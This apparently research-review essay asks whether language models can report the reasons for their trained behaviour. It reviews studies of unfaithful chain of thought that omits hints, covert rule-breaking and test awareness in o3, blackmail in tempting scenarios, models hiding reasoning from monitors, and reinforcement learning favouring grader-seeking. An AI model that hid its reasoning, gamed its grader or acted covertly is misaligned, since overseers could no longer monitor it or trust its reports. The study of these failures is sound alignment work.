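1. Teach a model to solve measuring problems by several methods with written steps, and confirm that it finds the short method when one exists.
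2. Make copies and give them 0, 1, 5, 40 or 1,000 set problems that only B − A − 2C solves. Fill up the rest of the training with other arithmetic, so that every copy gets the same amount.
3. Train half the copies on solutions with written steps and the other half on the final list of pours alone.
4. Give every copy critical and extinction problems, and have it answer them once directly and once with written reasoning.

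The answer has to be the list of pours, because the amount of water would not reveal the method. If jars A, B and C hold 31, 64 and 2 and the goal is 29, both B − A − 2C and A − C work. If B holds 70 instead, B − A − 2C gives 35 and only A − C works. Lei and colleagues' results are a reason to check that the direct answers contain no reasoning.

Let S(n) be the share of critical problems that a copy solves by the practiced method after n set problems. When both groups answer directly, the extra persistence due to removing the steps in training is

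D = [S(n) − S(0)] for copies trained on pours alone − [S(n) − S(0)] for copies trained with steps.

Suppose that, after 40 set problems, S rises from 10 to 70 percent in copies trained on pours alone and from 10 to 40 percent in copies trained with written steps. D is then 30 percentage points. Practice with one method accounts for a 30-point rise in both groups, and training without the steps adds another 30 points in the first group. Subtracting S(0) also allows for the fact that copies used to writing steps may do badly when they must answer directly.

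| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Copies without set problems already prefer the long method | Pretraining or the wording of the task |
| Persistence grows with practice by the same amount in both groups | Practice with one method, whether or not the steps remain |
| Persistence grows more in copies trained on pours alone, but only when they answer directly | Compilation, with deliberation still able to correct it |
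| It grows more in those copies even when they write out their reasoning | Training on answers has also damaged deliberation |

Another group should practice the short method and take the same tests, as Egidi and Narduzzo did with the two routes in their card game. Both groups would favor the same formula if the preference came from pretraining, but they would differ if it came from practice. Repeating the tests with a request for the fewest pours would show how much the results depend on wording. Each condition would also need a few dozen training runs, because Tsilivis and colleagues found that some of their models learned to answer directly and others failed completely, depending on the random starting point.

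On extinction problems, some copies should also see how much water their pours produced and get a second try. According to *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023), studies of people suggest that seeing the old solution fail can break a mental set. A model that answers in a single pass doesn't get that feedback.

A cheaper version puts the set problems in the prompt instead of the training data, which is closer to a single session of Luchins's experiment. Anyone who can prompt the newest commercial models could run it. It would test whether a few dozen examples are enough to create a set, but not what happens when training removes the reasoning.

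## Can language models report the reasons for their trained behavior?

When asked how it got an answer, a model will usually give a sensible explanation, even if it wrote no reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such explanation with what had happened inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

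The model had actually used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, from the memorized fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model never had to carry the 1.

### How researchers traced the sum

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. These are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which approximates the original using 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something people can recognize. They then traced how the features influenced one another as the model produced its answer. To find out what a feature did in arithmetic, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from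 0 to 99. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

Because the replacement is only an approximation, the researchers also changed the activity of features in Claude itself. The 6-and-9 feature was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which required adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998, so the feature helps determine the last digit.

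Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. A single sum also cannot show how often models explain themselves wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The addition case fits the prediction that a distilled model's explanations will follow the textbook method. However, Claude might have taken the question as a request to justify its answer, which the textbook method does.

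In a medical example from the same study, Claude's explanation was right. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before Claude named the condition, and when the researchers suppressed them, it suggested loss of appetite instead. But a medical textbook would give the same explanation, so Claude could have produced it without access to its own processing.

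### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's reports might be more reliable if it reasons in writing before it answers, much as people give better reports while working on a problem than afterwards. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues (not the team that made *MedEinst*) tested whether such reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favored one option. If a model switched to that option when the hint was added, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

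*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was, if anything, longer. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always favored a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

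| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| An answer key in the question's data lists this answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79% |

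The overall rate was 70 percent, and individual models ranged from 40 to 90. These figures are much higher than those from 2025, but newer models cannot explain all of the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested both times and its rate rose from 39 to 75 percent. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor hint, a method that began by searching for telltale phrases gave 97 percent, while the judge gave 54 percent. Many models apparently mentioned the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. When Young added no text and only moved the favored option to first place, models still switched to it 186 times. If chance produced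 about as many switches with the other hints, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 in the first row, and in those cases the hint would have had no influence for the reasoning to report.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to hint tests, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to generate arguments for option B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B. Its reasoning would omit the hint but correctly record how it reached the answer. A shopper who talks about the knit of the stockings may be in a similar position.

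Young also found that models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer, so a user who reads only the answer would not learn about it. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 88 percent of cases, but the final answer did in only 29 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Final answers are shorter and have less room for such details, but the models had the information, since they had just written it in their reasoning.

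Some of the newest models may put less of their reasoning into words. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. One suspected reason is a change in Astra's design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that Astra has a new architecture that could hide more of its reasoning. A model's written reasoning can therefore become less complete even if nobody trains the model to leave steps out.

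### Describing a tendency

Models do better when researchers ask what they tend to do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a narrower set of examples. Some models were trained on examples of risky choices. No example described the choices as risky or told the model anything about itself, but when asked, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions another case from this work, in which a model trained to write unsafe code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

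The models could not have copied these descriptions from the training examples, but the descriptions may not come from introspection either. Training a model to take risks may also make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model's weights is enough to produce such self-descriptions. This result fits the simpler explanation but does not rule out introspection.

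Models' self-descriptions can also change as later training changes their behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models in a way that made them behave harmfully, then trained them to behave well again. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second. A harmful model might rate itself this way for effect, but the ratings still gave the researchers useful information.

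In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for a more exact report. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. "Macbeth," for example, chose between condos that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers assigned each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

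The researchers then used a fresh set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each feature. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions. Their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos could not explain the result.

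Training improved the reports. Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also made the models better at reporting preferences they had before any fine-tuning, so they had learned more than the weights of particular characters.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it might have been reporting what it had learned about a character rather than about itself. The attribute weights also summarize a model's choices across many cases. A model could know that it dislikes high ceilings without knowing how it compared two particular condos, just as Claude could know that it is good at addition without knowing how it adds.

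Self-knowledge is much harder to find in behavior that nobody has recently trained into a model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict how they would act in nine tests of behavior such as giving in when a user objects. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (0.04). When the models saw the actual test items first, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when they predicted the behavior of "capable AI agents in general," and other models' predictions about themselves were at least as accurate. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which compares a person's report with an outsider's guess, these models showed no self-knowledge. The most advanced models did not do detectably better.

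Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training changed the behavior they were predicting, and the improvement did not carry over widely. Plunkett and colleagues' more hopeful result may depend on the kind of preference they used. A random dislike of high ceilings, learned from dozens of examples, is distinctive enough to show up in a report, whereas a model's ordinary habits mostly resemble those of other AI assistants.

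### Noticing a planted thought

To test whether a model can report its current internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore planted known concepts in several Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust," subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations in a new conversation. Lindsey told the model that someone might plant a concept this way and asked whether it noticed anything.

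The model succeeded if it said it had detected something before using the word, and identified it correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect a thought. Planting a thought also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Meaningless random changes, even at a greater strength, led it to report a thought in only nine of 100 trials.

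Most attempts failed. After Lindsey planted the concept "ocean," for example, the model replied that it noticed nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept.

In an experiment resembling the one with the switched photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread," into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident, whereas most people defended the photograph they had not chosen. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the reply, the model answered that it had meant to say the word. Its answer evidently depended on a trace of its earlier state, and a false trace could make that answer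 wrong.

These results show that a model can sometimes report a concept that is active inside it. Reporting a procedure is harder, because the model would have to describe how several internal states led to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to report the estimate, the last digit and how it combined them. It is also an older and weaker model than Opus 4.1, so a newer model might do better on the same question.

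### Reading the activations from outside

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations without relying on what it says about itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the description. They measured quality as

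FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many examples. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They tested the descriptions on a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish with the word "rabbit." The description of its activations at the end of the previous line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed this to a mouse, turned the edited description back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the model replaced "rabbit" about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house." The description therefore captured something that influenced what the model wrote next.

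However, the descriptions can also be confabulated. They sometimes include plainly false claims about the text, although the general theme is usually right. A description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The reward may encourage this, since a king's name could help the second copy recover the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur in neighboring descriptions and check them by other methods. Other tools avoid full sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one in *Circuits Updates* that reads out individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers.

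In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to building tools with more immediate uses in safety. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood and that some of the most useful methods could get worse as AI develops.

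### The trainers' reasons

Even a perfect report of a model's activations might not reveal why its developers trained it to behave as it does. Betley and colleagues made models risk-seeking to see whether the models would notice. A brokerage could use the same training examples because its clients like risky investments. Training would produce the same model in both cases, so nothing inside it could show which reason its trainers had. To give the right reason, the model would have to learn it from other text or guess it.

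A model's guess about its trainers' reasons may often be right. Asked why it won't explain how to make a poison, a model can answer that someone might get hurt, and its developers probably had that in mind. But it would give the same answer if they had mainly been worried about a lawsuit. None of these experiments tested whether models can report their trainers' reasons. A good test would need a reason that an outsider could not guess, much as Plunkett and colleagues needed random weights.

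Sometimes a trained behavior has no reason behind it for the model to report. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations from one such conversation and found signs that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. The activations suggested what the model had assumed about the user, but the researchers needed the training data to learn that the behavior came from a mistake.

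## Does learning the reasons keep a procedure open to change?

Developers could include the reasons for a behavior in a model's training, instead of leaving the model to infer them. The hope is that the model will then detect when a reason no longer applies. Psychologists have tested a similar idea with people by explaining how a machine works to some and teaching others only which switches to press.

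### Firing the phasers

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) had 40 people learn to use a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned a story based on *Star Trek*, in which the panel fires a starship's phasers. Power flows from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators, either of which can supply the phasers. One light shows that the booster works, and another shows that the main accumulator does. This group had to pass a quiz on the story and could see a diagram of the system during training.

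Everyone then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for breakdowns. Four of these were deliberately inefficient. People following them went through the whole firing sequence before giving up on it, even though the lights showed from the start that it would fail.

The first test came right after training. In the second, the experimenters asked people to look for shortcuts. The third came a week later, with no mention of shortcuts.

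| | Learned by rote | Learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct right after training | 70% | 82% |
| Correct when asked to look for shortcuts | 60% | 81% |
| Correct a week later | 71% | 78% |
| Took a shortcut a week later, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught, a week later | 19.2 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

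The inefficient procedures resemble Luchins's critical problems, because the familiar method still works but a shorter one exists. When asked for shortcuts, the rote group found one only about one time in six and made more mistakes. The other group found one about three times in five and stayed as accurate as before. Asking for shortcuts helped the rote group about as little as "Don't be blind" helped some of Luchins's schoolchildren.

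People spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the explanation, but it saved them only about 760 seconds in learning the ten procedures. At that rate, they would have had to learn 15 procedures to make up the time. About four-fifths of the saving came from three of the ten: the first one people learned, and the two that introduced switching to the other accumulator when one fails. On the other seven, the groups did not differ reliably.

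Knowing how the panel worked did not keep people from overusing a familiar response. In one breakdown, the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers don't fire. The fault must be in the phasers, so trying the other accumulator is pointless. About 80 percent of the people who had learned the diagram tried it anyway, as did 90 percent of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair think that both groups had reduced several procedures to a single rule of always trying the other accumulator before giving up. People who had learned the diagram also sometimes trusted their theory of the machine when they should have pressed a button to check. Judging by the published percentages, they wrongly gave up without pressing the first button about 49 times, compared with 15 for the rote group.

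In a second experiment, ten students had to discover the procedures for themselves. The five who knew the diagram first fired the phasers after an average of 7.4 actions, when seven were necessary. Four of the other five started with an easier route that needed only five actions, and took 26. But by their last round of breakdowns both groups needed about eight actions each time. The explanation had helped them find a good procedure, and once they had one it made little difference. (With five people in each group, a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.)

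Kieras and Bovair therefore expect an explanation to be of little use for a simple or well-practiced procedure. Most people use a telephone without knowing how the network connects a call. An explanation should help more, they expect, when something breaks, or when the user has a new goal or has forgotten some steps. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concludes that people benefit from information that lets them work out the exact steps, not from knowing a device's overall function or general principles. By that standard, telling a manioc cook about cyanide is much more useful than telling her that the long procedure keeps her family healthy.

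However, the panel did not change after training, and the shortcuts had been available all along. The experiment therefore shows that people who know the reasons for a procedure can improve it, but only suggests that they would abandon it if those reasons no longer applied.

### Adaptive experts

In 1986, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. *Routine experts* are fast and accurate on familiar problems. *Adaptive experts* also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones when conditions change. Hatano and Inagaki thought people are more likely to become adaptive if their circumstances vary, if the people around them care about understanding as well as results, and if they can experiment without losing much, unlike someone whose pay depends on every performance.

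Inagaki later compared kindergarten children who had raised goldfish at home with children who hadn't. The goldfish owners were better at predicting how an unfamiliar animal, a frog, would react, and they often reasoned by analogy with their goldfish. Inagaki didn't assign the children to keep goldfish, so the two groups' families may have differed in other ways.

Experiments on the equal sign give better evidence, because the researchers decided who learned what. In 1999, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Martha Alibali taught some children what the equal sign means, without showing them how to solve any problems. They taught others a procedure for problems like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. Many children in the first group worked out a correct procedure themselves and adapted it to new kinds of problem. Those in the second group learned the procedure but were less able to adapt it. Learning it also improved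 their understanding of the equal sign, so understanding and procedural skill each helped children gain the other.

In a 1991 study by Michelle Perry, children who learned only the principle behind a type of equation transferred it to new problems more often than children who learned the principle and a procedure in the same lesson. This gives some reason to doubt that the two should be taught together. Perhaps a child who has been told what to do sees no need to think about the principle.

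Varied practice is another way to keep a skill flexible, and it doesn't require anyone to state a reason. In 1978, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had eight-year-olds toss beanbags at a target they couldn't see while throwing. Some practiced only at three feet. Others practiced at two and four feet, and were more accurate when both groups were tested at three. Later studies of movement have given mixed results, especially with adults. Varied practice also helps only with the conditions that vary, so a child who throws from many distances but always indoors doesn't learn to adjust for wind.

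### Training on the rules, then removing them

OpenAI introduced a method in December 2024 that gives a language model something like an explanation during training. It is called *deliberative alignment*, and in outline it has four steps:

1. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, and have a reasoning model answer requests while discussing the rules in its chain of thought.
2. Have another model, which can also see the rules, grade the results. Keep the good ones.
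3. Remove the rules from the prompt, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can see the rules.

The third step is a form of distillation. For a request x, with reasoning z and answer y that the model produced while it could see the rules, the loss is

−log p_θ(z, y | x).

Yu and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer. Here the model also learns to write the reasoning, so two processes that give the same answers for different reasons produce different training data. The model still deliberates, but it recalls the rules instead of reading them.

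But a model that recalls that its policy forbids instructions for making a weapon may not know the reason, like a physician who can quote the tetracycline rule but doesn't know that the drug affects bones. OpenAI found that a model trained this way only on ordinary English requests also handled requests in other languages and in code. That is useful, but the rule was the same in every case. The model had to recognize a forbidden request in an unfamiliar form, which it could do without knowing why it was forbidden.

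In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to use the method against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. They trained OpenAI's o3 on a short set of principles prohibiting such actions. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

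Anthropic has put more weight on reasons. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 explains most of its guidance. It warns that a model trained without explanation to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Later that year, Anthropic reported an experiment on scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail. Training on examples of good behavior alone reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 percent, while training on examples in which the model also discussed its values and the ethics of the case reduced it to 3 percent.

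This is close to the comparison between the two groups at the control panel, and the difference is large. But the second set of examples also contained more text and more deliberation, so the model may have learned to stop and think rather than to apply particular reasons.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published in October 2026, reorganizes its description of how models should behave around five values, because models need judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also explains existing principles more clearly, and that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and follow the principles. OpenAI has not yet published results, and it acknowledges that its models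 do not fully reflect the document.

### Using a reason or reciting it

A model that has read many explanations can repeat them fluently, but what it says may not describe what it does, as the model's account of addition showed. To find out whether a model uses a reason, researchers need cases where following the rule and acting on the reason would lead to different actions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a related complaint about the spec's new examples. In many of them, several considerations favor the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in a hard case. They would also make poor test questions, since a model could answer correctly by following any one of those considerations.

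Suppose a clinic's assistant must never tell callers the time of an appointment. One copy of a model learns that this is because the clinic can't verify who is calling, and another learns that it is because the assistant's schedule is often out of date. In every training example, the caller is unverified and the schedule is out of date, so both copies are trained on the same refusals. The test then changes one of these facts at a time.

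| New situation | If the reason is privacy | If the reason is accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patient, old schedule | Tell | Refuse |
| Unverified caller, current schedule | Refuse | Tell |

Let P₁ and P₂ be how often the copy trained on privacy tells the caller the time in the first and second situations, and A₁ and A₂ the same for the copy trained on accuracy. Then

U = ½[(P₁ − A₁) + (A₂ − P₂)]

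measures how far the reasons direct the answers. If both copies always refuse, U is 0, even if each can recite its reason perfectly. If both follow their reasons every time, U is 1. A third copy, trained on the refusals alone, would show what the model assumes without being told. Researchers could also edit the written reasoning, replacing privacy with accuracy just before the answer, to check that the answer depends on it.

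None of the results above includes this comparison. Good behavior in new situations cannot replace it, because models can achieve that without any reasons in their training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behavior more broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved even in subject areas left out of the training. The training rewarded the traits but did not explain them. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

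### What else varied training can teach

The human evidence suggests training a model on varied cases, so that it can't rely on one response that always works. But the model may find something else that works in every case, such as working out what the grader wants.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. To see why this could happen, suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one task, a method specific to that task gets 10,000 rounds of practice. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific method gets only 100, while a strategy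 that carries over completely between tasks still gets 10,000.

*Physics of RL* works this out in a toy model, in which a model either thinks about the grader or just does the task. With enough different environments, thinking about the grader comes to dominate even if it was very rare at first. This assumes that thinking about the grader gives better results on average at the start, and that skill at it transfers at least as well as ordinary skills do. A reader objected that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So variety should favor any general skill, and whether it favors a harmful one depends on what the tasks have in common.

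A trait can also spread without being what earns the reward. In its simplest form, the Price equation from evolutionary biology says that the average of a trait z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is how successful each individual is, w̄ is the average success and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and success go together. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and that these earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.5. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 50 to 58 percent in one round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that happened to go with quality still became more common, and a trait that went with poor quality became rarer.

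The evidence from large models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests four versions of o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This shows an effect of more training but does not isolate the effect of more varied training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

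Teaching reasons might counteract this. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motives less tightly than its actions, since many motives can produce the same rewarded behavior. Developers could therefore try to influence which of these motives a model connects with an action.

The clinic test would not show whether they had succeeded, because a model that optimizes for a high score could also get the full score on U. It could use the rule's stated purpose, protecting privacy, to predict that its grader would approve of telling a verified patient. To detect this, researchers would have to teach the model, as in the o3 test, that its grader now favors refusal in every case while the clinic still cares only about privacy. A model that had learned to maximize the grader's score would then stop telling verified patients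 when their appointments are, while one that had learned the reason would continue.
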